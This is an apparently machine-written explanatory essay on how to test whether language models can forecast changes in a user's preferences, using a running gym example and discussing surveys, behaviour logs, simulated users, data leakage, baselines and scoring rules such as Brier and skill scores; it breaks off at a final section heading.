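# Testing whether language models can forecast how a user's wishes will change

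## What it means to forecast a wish

Preference forecasting means predicting what a person will want in the future. Psychologists and economists have long studied how well people do this for themselves. It is now also a practical problem for AI assistants, which use large language models to answer questions and carry out tasks such as booking and buying. An assistant may work for the same user for months, with a record of everything the user has told it. In that time the user may change jobs, get bored, fall ill or acquire a new taste, so an instruction that suited them when they gave it may no longer suit them when the assistant carries it out.

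Suppose a user called Ruth joins a gym in January and asks her assistant to book the 6 a.m. class three times a week for the whole year. The assistant could make all the bookings that afternoon, but Ruth may not want them in April. In *Can financial incentives help people trying to establish new habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 690 new members of one gym. New members said they planned to come three times a week. Without incentives to attend, they averaged two visits in the first week and one a week by the end of the second month. If Ruth is typical, a prediction of her spring attendance based on her January request will be three times too high.

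### Recalling, updating and forecasting

Suppose that in March Ruth asks which classes she told the assistant to book. The assistant only has to find the answer in the record. This is recall of a stated preference, which is something the user has said she wants.

In April, while asking for a recipe, Ruth mentions that she has started late shifts at the hospital and gets to bed at two. She doesn't bring up the gym. If the assistant keeps booking 6 a.m. classes, it has remembered her instruction but is serving her badly, because her January wish is now a superseded preference, one she used to hold but no longer does. Updating means inferring from the shifts that she no longer wants the early classes, and then working out what would suit her instead, which is harder. The change has already happened, and the history contains evidence of it but doesn't state it directly.

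The assistant makes its forecast in January, when Ruth may not yet have applied for the hospital job. It has to estimate what she will want in April from her request, whatever it knows about new gym members in general, and perhaps a record of two earlier gym memberships that she let lapse. The estimate can only be a probability, and the assistant may not use anything it learns after January.

Forecasting means predicting a change in a user's wishes before it happens, while updating means recognizing it afterwards, and the two can be hard to separate. If Ruth had said in January that late shifts would begin in April, predicting the end of her early mornings would take much the same reasoning as noticing it afterwards. But most changes aren't announced, and forecasting those requires knowing how often and how fast people's wishes change. A model given the attendance figures above could predict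 a decline for Ruth without using anything she had said. Another model might pick up every hint in her messages and still predict that her wishes will be the same in December.

A language model can be given the relevant conversations and still fail to infer that a user's preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversation for each of several hundred users, whose preferences change after life events that they mention in passing. For 200 questions, each with five possible answers, the researchers cut the history down to the conversations that bore on the preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than either did with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Trouble finding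 the right conversation in a long record cannot explain the errors, since the shortened histories left little to search. The users are artificial, and what each "really" wants after an event is partly the designers' judgement, so the study is better evidence that recall and updating differ than of how much they differ. All the questions also concern changes that have already happened, so forecasting has to be tested separately.

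### What counts as a wish

"What Ruth wants" can mean what she says she wants, what she chooses, what she enjoys, or what she endorses on looking back. These can differ even for the same class, though the examples so far have given her only one wish at a time.

In a version of the example without the hospital job, Ruth has an ordinary spring. In April the assistant asks whether to keep the 6 a.m. bookings, and she says yes, definitely. She then cancels two out of three classes, usually at about 5:40. She enjoys the ones she attends and comes home cheerful. In December she looks back on the year, decides that the early starts cost her too much sleep, and wishes she had gone swimming at lunchtime.

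Suppose a model had predicted in January that by April Ruth would no longer want the 6 a.m. class. The forecast is false if the test is what she said in April or whether she enjoyed the class, and true if the test is her cancellations or her verdict in December. Until someone decides which of these counts, the forecast cannot be right or wrong, and two testers with the same data could give the same model opposite marks.

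What people say they want can differ from what they choose, even when they have had no time to change. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of these later choices from a person's earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions. As few as two past choices did as well as the instructions. The session lasted 27 minutes on average, so changing tastes are very unlikely to explain the gap. The participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions for them, the instructions predicted about as well as the earlier choices did. The difference is only three percentage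 points, and lotteries are very different from gym classes, but a stated preference is an imperfect report even when the user first makes it.

How closely people's choices match what they say they value also depends on how concretely they are asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with their ratings of answers from 21 models. People who said a quality mattered to them favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality. Something similar probably holds for Ruth. She may sincerely want to get fit, but knowing this may help very little in predicting which class she will attend.

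A person's choices can conflict with each other, which makes it hard to treat choices as the real wish and dismiss what the person says. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, analysed three years of records on 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who had chosen a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They chose the contract but on most days chose not to go, and it is not obvious which choice shows what they wanted. More generally, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face, and that it is unclear why behaviour should have authority over what an AI system ought to do.

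Enjoying an outcome is also different from wanting it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster without preference. Someone who watched only his choices would conclude that the two were equally good for him.

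Looking back also fails to recover what an experience was like at the time. Kahneman and his co-authors describe a trial with 682 patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination had finished. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was milder than what had come before. Although this group had more discomfort overall, they rated the whole procedure better afterwards.

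A person can endorse an experience without remembering it as pleasant. Ruth might remember her early mornings as miserable and still be glad of every one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a course of events "remains supported, rather than rejected" when the person judges it by the preferences they hold at the end. Somebody has to choose when the end is, and the choice can change the verdict. In June, with a charity run coming up, Ruth might approve of the same bookings she regrets in December. Philosophers sometimes appeal instead to what a person would want if they were rational and fully informed. Nobody can observe that, and the verdict of someone who has lived through the year is probably as close as a test will get.

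### Why wishes change

A forecaster needs some idea of what moves a wish. The main causes are these:

- Passing states, such as hunger, tiredness or mood, raise or lower a wish for hours or days.
- Habit changes how much a person wants something because they have already done or consumed it.
- Learning changes a wish because experience has taught the person what the thing is like.
- Life events, such as a new job, an injury or a baby, change what fits into the person's life.
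- Influence comes from friends, from advertisers, and from the assistant itself.

Suppose Ruth skips three classes in a row in February. The right forecast for April depends on why she skipped them, which the booking log doesn't show. If she was in low spirits that week, she will probably be back, and the assistant should leave the bookings alone. If she was starting to form a habit, the gap may have broken it, and each missed class makes the next one easier to miss. If she has found that she can't exercise before breakfast, she will most likely keep avoiding 6 a.m. classes, but a noon class might suit her very well. If an early shift is keeping her away, her wish may return when the early shifts end. And if a friend has talked her into running instead, the forecast depends largely on whether the friend keeps running.

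Passing states are also a problem because they influence instructions meant for later. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose in advance between healthy and unhealthy snacks, and found that how hungry people were when they chose affected what they picked for a future date. This is one form of projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones more than they will. Similarly, a user who has just had a restful holiday may request a year of 6 a.m. classes partly because they feel rested.

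The same act can also weaken a wish in the short term and strengthen it later. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* starts from the observation that consuming something makes it less attractive in the near future, and that this effect wears off at a rate that depends on the good. Consumption also builds habit, which increases later wanting. A hard class on Monday could therefore make Ruth less keen on Tuesday's and more keen on next month's. But repetition does not guarantee a habit. Carrera and her co-authors offered some new gym members $30 or $60 for making nine visits in six weeks, and found no effect on how often those members came after the payments stopped.

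The cause of a user's behaviour is often unclear from the behaviour alone. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses a million records of what real users engaged with online, and follows 1,554 cases of one user's interest in one category over time. The user kept returning to the category in 77% of cases, and the interest faded in 13%. Sudden bursts of interest were more ambiguous, because they can come from a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a lasting interest, and these may look alike at the time.

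Life events are easier to spot, but most of them seem to change wishes little. Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to set realistic rates of change for their simulated users. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale. They rated them again two weeks later. Of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, 17.5% came with a shift of at least three points in two to five of the six preferences. Some of these shifts would presumably have occurred without any event, since people do not rate the same thing identically twice, and the estimate doesn't correct for this. A forecaster who rewrites Ruth's whole profile because she mentioned a new job will usually be overreacting.

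### Two questions

Suppose an assistant handles all of this well and in January estimates a 20% chance that Ruth will still want the 6 a.m. class in April. That estimate alone doesn't determine what to do next. The assistant could book the whole year, as she asked, book until March and wait, or tell her the estimate and let her choose.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper example. Alice has health problems, and she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. Even if the assistant predicted this from the first day, it would still have to decide whether to follow her earlier or later instructions. An assistant's actions can also change the wishes it is trying to forecast. If Ruth's assistant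 books her classes only until March, she may stop going because she has no class booked, and the forecast will then look more accurate than it was.

There are therefore two independent questions. The first is whether language models can forecast how a user's wishes will change more accurately than someone who assumes they will stay the same. The second is whether an assistant that has such a forecast should act on it or on what the user says today.

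## Collecting evidence of what people later wanted

Suppose a model forecasts in January whether a user named Ruth will want to go to the gym in April. To score the forecast, a tester has to find out what she wanted in April. The tester can ask her the same questions in both months, check the gym's attendance records, or ask her afterwards whether she is glad she went. A tester who can't wait until April can instead simulate a similar user, whose wishes are known because a program sets them.

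Surveys measure what people say they want, logs measure what they do, and later verdicts measure what they endorse in hindsight. If Ruth said yes in an April survey, cancelled most of her classes and regretted the year in December, the survey would show no change in her wishes, but the logs and her later verdict would. Simulated users only reproduce their designers' assumptions about people.

### Asking the same people again

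Long-running panels such as the Dutch LISS panel follow the same people for years, but most of their questions are broader than the everyday preferences an assistant deals with. With HorizonBench, Li and colleagues released a dataset from a 13-week study of 160 people that is closer to what a tester needs. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as how spicy they like their food or how hard they like to exercise. Others were closer to values, such as seeking recognition or making sacrifices to help others.

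In the first survey, participants also predicted their own ratings at two-week intervals up to twelve weeks ahead. In later surveys, they made new predictions for the remaining dates. Each rating in the last survey therefore has up to six self-forecasts, and a tester can compare a model's forecast with the one the person made on the same day.

In the other part of the study, participants rated six preferences before each planned event and again two weeks later, when they also reported whether the event had happened. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings and 960 event reports. At most 58,240 of the ratings (160 people × 7 surveys × 52 preferences) concern the 52 recurring preferences, so at least 24,784 concern preferences tied to events.

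Li and colleagues' figure of 17.5% for events that changed preferences depends on counting only moves of at least three points, in either direction, in two to five of the six ratings. They chose three points to capture large changes, and also worked out the result for other thresholds, using the same 470 events:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that qualify | Ratings moved per qualifying event | Average size of those moves |
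|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

The threshold for counting a change in ratings determines whether most planned events appear to change people's preferences or hardly any do. A three-point threshold is strict, since it is half the distance between the ends of the scale. A two-point change might well matter when an assistant is choosing between a 6 a.m. class and a noon class, but a one-point change from 5 to 6 may mean nothing. A tester who uses a threshold should report results for several, or avoid the problem by scoring predicted ratings directly.

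The upper limit is five because the simulator that Li and colleagues were calibrating changes two to five preferences at a time, so an event that moved all six ratings doesn't qualify. This exclusion probably matters little at the three-point threshold, where qualifying events moved 2.61 ratings on average. It may matter a good deal at the one-point threshold, in which case the 69.6% is an underestimate of how often at least two ratings moved.

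### Who took part, and the missing comparison

The participants were unusual in their work, age and marital status. Of the 160, 139 (87%) worked in data annotation or AI training, where people may spend much of the day rating things. That experience could make their ratings more consistent than most people's, or more hurried and careless. All but one gave their age as between 18 and 39, and 128 were single. Young single people probably have more new experiences ahead of them than retired couples do, and more freedom to act on a new taste. The events were also unusual because participants had planned them. People rarely know two weeks ahead that they will fall ill or be made redundant, and an assistant is most likely to fail to anticipate events of this kind. The surveys did ask about other significant life events, so the data can partly address this limitation.

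A more serious weakness is that the main estimate has no comparison group of people whose event did not happen, so it is unclear how much of the 17.5% would have occurred anyway.

The dataset already contains a possible comparison group: people whose plans fell through. The main estimate includes events that participants reported as completed or underway, but not those reported as delayed or as cancelled or postponed. People whose plans fell through had also picked six preferences beforehand, and where they rated them again, changes can be counted in the same way. If 12% of the cancelled events came with a "change", the events that went ahead would have added only 5.5 percentage points.

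Cancelled events would be an imperfect control. Someone may cancel a climbing trip because she has lost interest in climbing, so the change in taste caused the cancellation. A family crisis could both stop the trip and change what she wants. Events delayed by bad weather would be a better control, if there are enough of them.

Each person can also serve as their own comparison. The later surveys still included preferences tied to an earlier event, so a tester can check how far those preferences moved in a fortnight after the event was over. The later ratings also help to show whether a shift lasted. If someone's ratings go 6, 3, 6, the 3 is more likely to reflect a bad day than a new taste.

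### Ratings that move when tastes don't

People often answer the same question differently a second time because they are tired, hesitate between two options or misread the scale. Retest consistency is how often, or how closely, a person's second answer matches the first. A tester needs to know this before treating a difference between two surveys as a change of mind.

Suppose Ruth's tastes are fixed and her true rating for each of six preferences is 5, but one answer in twenty, at random, comes out as 2. A given rating changes by three points between two surveys if exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The probability that none of the six ratings changes is 0.905⁶ = 0.549, and the probability that exactly one changes is 6 × 0.095 × 0.905⁵ = 0.346. The remaining probability is 0.105, nearly all of it from cases where two to five ratings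 change. By the count Li and colleagues used, 10.5% of events would appear to have changed Ruth's preferences even though they stayed the same.

The error rate of one in twenty is invented, and most real errors are probably smaller than three points. But Ruth is still fairly consistent, giving the same answer twice 90.5% of the time. If real participants made errors like hers, more than half of the 17.5% could be noise.

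### Scoring models against people's own consistency

Studies of digital twins have made the most use of retest consistency. A digital twin is a language model that receives a person's answers to many questions and then tries to answer new ones as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over three surveys, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth, two to four weeks after people had first answered them. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy was 1 if two answers matched and 0 otherwise. For a numerical one it was

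accuracy = 1 − |first answer − second answer| ÷ range of possible answers,

so a person who answers 5 and later 6 on a seven-point scale scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

On this measure, people's own repeated answers averaged 81.7%, the twins' predictions averaged 71.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins therefore closed 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. This is more informative than dividing the twins' score by people's own, which gives about 88%. That figure makes the predictions look close to the best possible, but random guessing gets 72% by the same calculation.

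Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a model two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults along with their survey answers. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people repeated their own answers after two weeks 79.5% of the time. The simulations matched people's original answers 72.8% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. The simulations therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

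A model can also achieve fairly high accuracy with almost no information about individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies. The digital twins' accuracy was 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 with no personal information, so nearly all of the accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was only about 0.20. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling simulated answers among people would leave the overall averages unchanged but remove all information about any particular person. An assistant serves one particular person, so a test of it should include a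 measure that would drop sharply if the answers were shuffled.

Researchers often adjust a correlation for noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the two sets of answers. On survey questions with ordered answers, this raised the correlation Park and colleagues found between simulations and people from 0.64 to 0.74. The adjustment is reasonable for estimating how well a model captures people's underlying attitudes, but it doesn't make the model's next prediction more accurate.

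The retest figure is also what the no-change baseline would score over the same interval, since that baseline predicts that people will repeat their last answer. The twins in Toubia and colleagues' study were not given the person's earlier answers to the test questions, and they scored ten points lower than those answers did. Over a few weeks, an assistant that already has the user's answer would usually predict better by repeating it than by reasoning its way to a new one.

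A good forecaster can score higher than retest consistency. In the example above, copying Ruth's last answer is right 90.5% of the time, but a forecaster who had worked out from many answers that her taste was a steady 5 would be right 95% of the time.

The gap between test and retest is hard to choose. Two weeks is long enough for some people to change their minds, so retest differences mix noise with real change. After only an hour, people may remember their answers and repeat them. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a few questions about each kind of preference after a day or two, because some kinds are more consistent than others. In economic games with real money, Park and colleagues' participants changed their choices by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when retested. Predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28, so a forecast based on personal information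 had little room to do better.

### Reading behaviour logs

Logs record what people did without relying on their memory or their willingness to answer surveys. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from the logs of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Over three months these users produced 2.12 million interactions of 22 kinds, including watching, liking, searching and buying.

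Logs are much weaker evidence of why people did things than of what they did, as with Ruth's skipped classes. If a user stops watching cooking videos, they may have lost interest, or the platform may have stopped offering them. Skipping a video is also poor evidence of dislike, since users passed up most of what they could have liked, shared or bought.

The evidence that explains a choice may also lie outside the log. Chen and colleagues used a model to trace 180 purchases and similar decisions back through users' histories, then checked the results by hand. More than 60% of the decisions drew on something from over three days earlier, and 81.8% involved more than one part of the platform, such as a search followed by a live stream. Even with checking, deciding that one thing led to another is partly a judgement. Still, a tester who has only shopping records will not see what led to many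 of the users' wishes.

### Asking for a verdict afterwards

Logs and advance ratings can't show whether someone was glad of what they did. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people's social media use for a week. When a participant closed one of the apps, their phone could prompt them to rate how much they regretted the session, from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 1,445 sessions.

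Some people regretted their sessions more than others on average, but these differences between people explained only about a fifth of the variation. The intraclass correlation, which is the variance between people divided by the total variance, was 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.35). The other 80% was variation between sessions of the same person. Some of that must be noise in the ratings, though nobody can relive a session to check how much, so 80% is an upper limit on how much the real verdicts varied.

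A single rating from a user is therefore poor evidence of how they usually feel. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings as *n*ρ ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ρ at 0.20, it takes 16 ratings to reach a reliability of 0.8. For an assistant, though, the variation within a person may be the useful part. Ruth benefits more from knowing which classes she will be glad she went to than from knowing how she generally feels about the gym.

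Ahmed and colleagues found that regret about a session was more strongly associated with running past the intended time than with the session's length. In a model that included both, the coefficient was 0.72 for the gap between intended and actual time and 0.18 for duration. Logs record how long a session lasted but not how long the person meant it to last. However, participants rated their regret and the gap at the same moment, so annoyance about a session could have raised both ratings.

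The participants were mostly students, and one supplied 245 of the sessions while another supplied 22. They gave their verdicts within an hour of use, and nobody asked them months later what they thought of their scrolling, which a test of long-term endorsement would require.

### Simulating users

With simulated users, the tester knows exactly when a preference changed and what it changed to, because a program made the change. Simulated users also cost little, and the tester can rerun the same life with one detail changed. But the tester has to set how often preferences change, and any error in the estimate behind that rate carries over into the simulation. Li and colleagues gave each life event a 15% chance of changing a simulated user's preferences, based on the 17.5% they had measured. If much of that 17.5% is noise, their simulated users change their preferences too often.

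Chen and colleagues' evidence seems to point the other way. They compared how fast interests shifted among Kuaishou users and among the simulated people in LoCoMo, a set of long artificial conversations. A model sorted each person's activity into interest categories, and the researchers compared the categories from one day with those from the next. Their measure of drift was

drift = 1 − (categories present on both days ÷ categories present on either day).

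If someone watches cooking, football and news on Monday and cooking, football and cars on Tuesday, two of the four categories are shared, so drift is 0.5. Real users averaged 0.63 and simulated users averaged 0.17.

These figures show that the simulated people were more repetitive from day to day, but they are weak evidence about changes of taste. A user with ten permanent interests who watches videos about three of them each day, chosen at random, would have an average drift of 0.80. That is higher than for the real users, although the interests never change. The comparison also sets app use against conversation, and people don't talk about everything they watch. A better check would compare days two months apart with consecutive days. Only the extra difference between the days two months apart would suggest that interests had changed.

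Simulated users differ from real ones in other ways that matter for forecasting. When Chen and colleagues used language models to simulate Kuaishou users, the models greatly overestimated how often people would like, share or buy things, and were too polite to customer service. The simulated users were also too similar to each other. The variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people for real users, but between 0.7 and 0.87 times for simulated ones. In a simulated gym with members like these, too few would quit, and a forecaster could learn too much about the other members from any one of them.

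More elaborate simulations can have the same bias. *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated people whose goals and interests develop over 60 days. In early runs, the model kept choosing good outcomes even when instructed to consider setbacks, and long projects finished implausibly fast. The researchers reduced the problem by generating several possible outcomes and picking one at random. They scored the simulated lives for coherence, and they state that these scores do not measure how closely the simulations match real people.

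When one language model writes the simulated users and another forecasts their wishes, the two may share assumptions about how lives go. The forecaster can then score well by predicting what a model would write. A tester can check for this by running the same forecasts on a smaller group of real people and seeing whether the forecaster scores as well.

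## Setting the forecasting question and scoring the answers

To test forecasts against records of what people later wanted, a tester has to turn the records into questions with definite answers. "Will Ruth lose interest in the gym?" is too vague to score. In January, the tester could instead write, "On 15 April the assistant will ask Ruth which class she wants the following week. Will she choose the 6 a.m. class, the noon class, another class or none?" This fixes the forecast date, the later date, the measure that counts as her wish (here, what she says) and the possible answers. One answer has to be her current wish, because that is the no-change baseline's forecast.

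The tester should also decide in January which wishes to ask about. Someone who picks them in April will tend to pick the ones that changed, and a model can then score well by predicting change everywhere. The tester also needs a rule for users who drop out. If Ruth deletes the app in March, nobody will learn what she wanted in April, and leaving out everyone who drops out will probably make wishes look more stable than they are.

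### Keeping later information out

The model may use only what was available on the forecast date. Cutting off a message history is easy. Alexandre's *Agentic Taste Modeling*, for example, ended users' Twitter archives the month before the tweets to be predicted. Records that somebody overwrote after the forecast date are harder to spot.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, found a leak while testing whether language models can predict which cancer trials will run to completion. When a trial ends, the public registry replaces its planned enrolment with the actual number of patients. Trials that stop early have usually fallen short of the planned number, so a figure that looks like part of the trial's design can reveal its outcome. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment had an AUC of 0.755. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen completed trial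 ranks above a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Planned enrolment alone gave 0.455, no better than guessing.

An assistant's memory can leak later information in the same way. If the assistant updates its profile of Ruth as it learns, a copy exported in May may list "prefers noon classes", and a "January" forecast made from that copy is not a valid test. The tester needs dated copies of the profile, or has to rebuild it from dated messages.

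Other people's data can also leak information about the future when a tester uses them to train a model or estimate a baseline. Researchers have studied this closely in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Many of them use a leave-one-out split, which holds back each user's last action for testing and trains on everything else. Suppose a gym opens a noon class in March, Ruth's last booking is for that class a week later, and other members' bookings run to December. The training data then show that the class became popular, which nobody could have known when Ruth booked. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) argues that random and leave-one-out splits can't avoid this problem when users' histories overlap in time. *SplitLight* (2026) found that the training and test periods overlapped almost completely under leave-one-out.

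The remedy is to split everyone's data at the same calendar date, training on what came before and testing on what came after. *Time to Split* (2025) compared ways of splitting the data and found that leave-one-out agreed less well with realistic evaluation and could change which model ranked best. *HORIZON* (2026) also keeps some users out of training to test whether a method works for new users.

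Fezzi's trials give an idea of how much a random split can raise scores. Simple text models scored at most 0.597 when trained on older trials, or when all the trials of one drug programme stayed on the same side of the split. With a random split, the top score rose to 0.667, because the models could train on some trials of a drug and be tested on others. Similarly, a user's April answers about food would help predict their April answers about restaurants, but a forecaster in January has neither.

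### Outcomes the model already knows

A language model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast. This is unlikely for private conversations with an assistant, but more likely for tweets, reviews and published survey data. Fezzi gave four models the design of each trial without its title or registry number, and they returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of trials. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was not a useful check, since they said yes for at least 89% of trials.

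Training data can leak information about the outcome even if Ruth's own answers are not online. A model trained in 2026 has information about which diets and exercise fads took off in 2025, which gives it an unfair advantage on a forecast dated January 2025. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why even partial leakage is a problem. Suppose a forecaster without leaked information gives 40% to something that then happens. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the squared error, so moving it halfway removes 75%.

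A lower score after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end, doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers to earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers, but four did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated.

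*OracleProto* (2026) notes that the effective cutoff can vary by source and topic, so it is safer to use only outcomes from some time after the stated cutoff. In Fezzi's test, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 on the main set of trials without enrolment figures, and from 0.57 to 0.72 on trials resolved after the earliest published cutoff. Some of that drop may have come from harder trials. The cleanest method is to collect forecasts today and wait for the outcomes, though the model may be obsolete by the time a twelve-month forecast can be scored.

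### What to compare the forecasts with

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, used a long-running American panel to predict people's answers in 2019 from their answers in earlier years. The best of 35 open-weight models was right 65% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how many people repeated their previous answer. If 70% did, copying each person's previous answer would have been more accurate than using the model.

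The no-change baseline, which copies the previous answer forward, can be very strong. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) tried to predict the next day's answers to 45 questionnaire items about intensive care patients. None of their models consistently beat methods that mostly carried the previous day's answers forward, and one fine-tuned model's predictions differed from plain copying in only two answers. Clinicians could see the previous day's form, which may have made the answers more stable than the patients were. Showing users their last rating before asking for a new one could have the same effect. A model that beats this baseline can predict some change, but it may have learned only how people in general change.

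The second baseline adds the average drift of similar people. For Ruth, it would predict the decline in visits that Carrera and colleagues recorded among other new gym members. For wishes with named options, the tester can count how often people switched from each option to each of the others. The drift estimate should also depend on a person's starting rating. Some people who rate a class 7 are having an unusually good day, so their next rating will tend to be lower even if their taste is constant. A forecaster who has noticed only this will seem to predict a change in taste. To beat the average-drift baseline, a forecaster has to know something about the particular user.

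A third comparison is the person's self-forecast, made on the same day as the model's. It can be hard to beat, because Ruth may know that she has applied for a hospital job and not have told the assistant. But people can also be poor at predicting their own tastes. Rozin's *Time management* (2009) reports that participants predicted very badly how their liking for new foods and body products would change over a week of use, repeating an earlier finding from Kahneman and Snell's *Predicting a changing taste* (1992). If a model can't beat the self-forecast, the assistant would do better to ask the user.

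In the 13-week dataset from Li and colleagues, participants could explain ratings that differed from an earlier forecast by two points or more, which may have reminded them of the forecast. Anyone who then adjusted a rating to match it would make the self-forecasts look more accurate than they were.

The last baseline uses reports from people who have already had the experience. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues had 25 women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how another woman had rated a date with him. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), seeing the other woman's rating cut the prediction error by 49%, yet 84% of participants expected the profile to be more useful. In a second experiment, 88 students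 predicted how they would feel about an unflattering assessment of their personality. Seeing another student's reaction cut the error by 63% compared with reading descriptions of the personality types. In a later project funded by the National Science Foundation, researchers replicated the effect in Korea and found that reports from strangers were as useful as those from friends.

For Ruth, this baseline would be the average April verdict of people who had started the same 6 a.m. class earlier. Unlike the average-drift baseline, it doesn't use how keen she is in January. The experiments were small and concerned feelings only minutes ahead, so they don't show that the method works for wishes months ahead. Gilbert and his co-authors also say, in a passage quoted by the science blog MindBlog (2009), that others' reports predict better than imagination only when people differ little and imagination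 is badly wrong. A model that forecasts better than this baseline has probably picked up how the user differs from the others.

### What each score hides

The model should give a probability for every option. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the option the model rated most likely was right. This measure ignores most of the information in the probabilities, since a correct guess at 51% counts the same as one at 99%.

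The Brier score uses the probabilities. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the assistant gives a 20% chance that Ruth will still want the early class, the score is 0.04 if she doesn't and 0.64 if she does. With several options, the tester adds up the squared errors across them. But a low score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 5% of wishes change, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 and knows nothing about anyone.

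The skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

A skill score of 1 means the forecast is perfect, 0 means it is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. The score means little unless the tester names the baseline, because even a weak forecast can look good against a poor baseline.

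A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that those given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Models can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. In Fezzi's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an AUC of 0.767 but answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the completion rate of older trials, so its skill was −0.16. Adjusting its probabilities using results from other trials improved the Brier score to 0.148 and the skill to 0.23. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if 20% of wishes change, a forecaster that gives every wish a 20% chance of changing is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish Ruth's wishes from anyone else's.

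For ratings, a tester can also correlate predicted changes with actual ones. Correlating the ratings themselves is much less informative. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated American consumer confidence and predicted the level of a monthly index with a correlation of 0.975, but copying the previous month's level gave 0.967. Their correlation for month-to-month changes was 0.48. Correlating changes still ignores the size of the errors. If a model predicts that three ratings will rise by 1, 2 and 3 points, and they change by −2, −1 and 0, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every forecast is three points too high. The tester should therefore also report the average error in points.

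### Two hundred wishes

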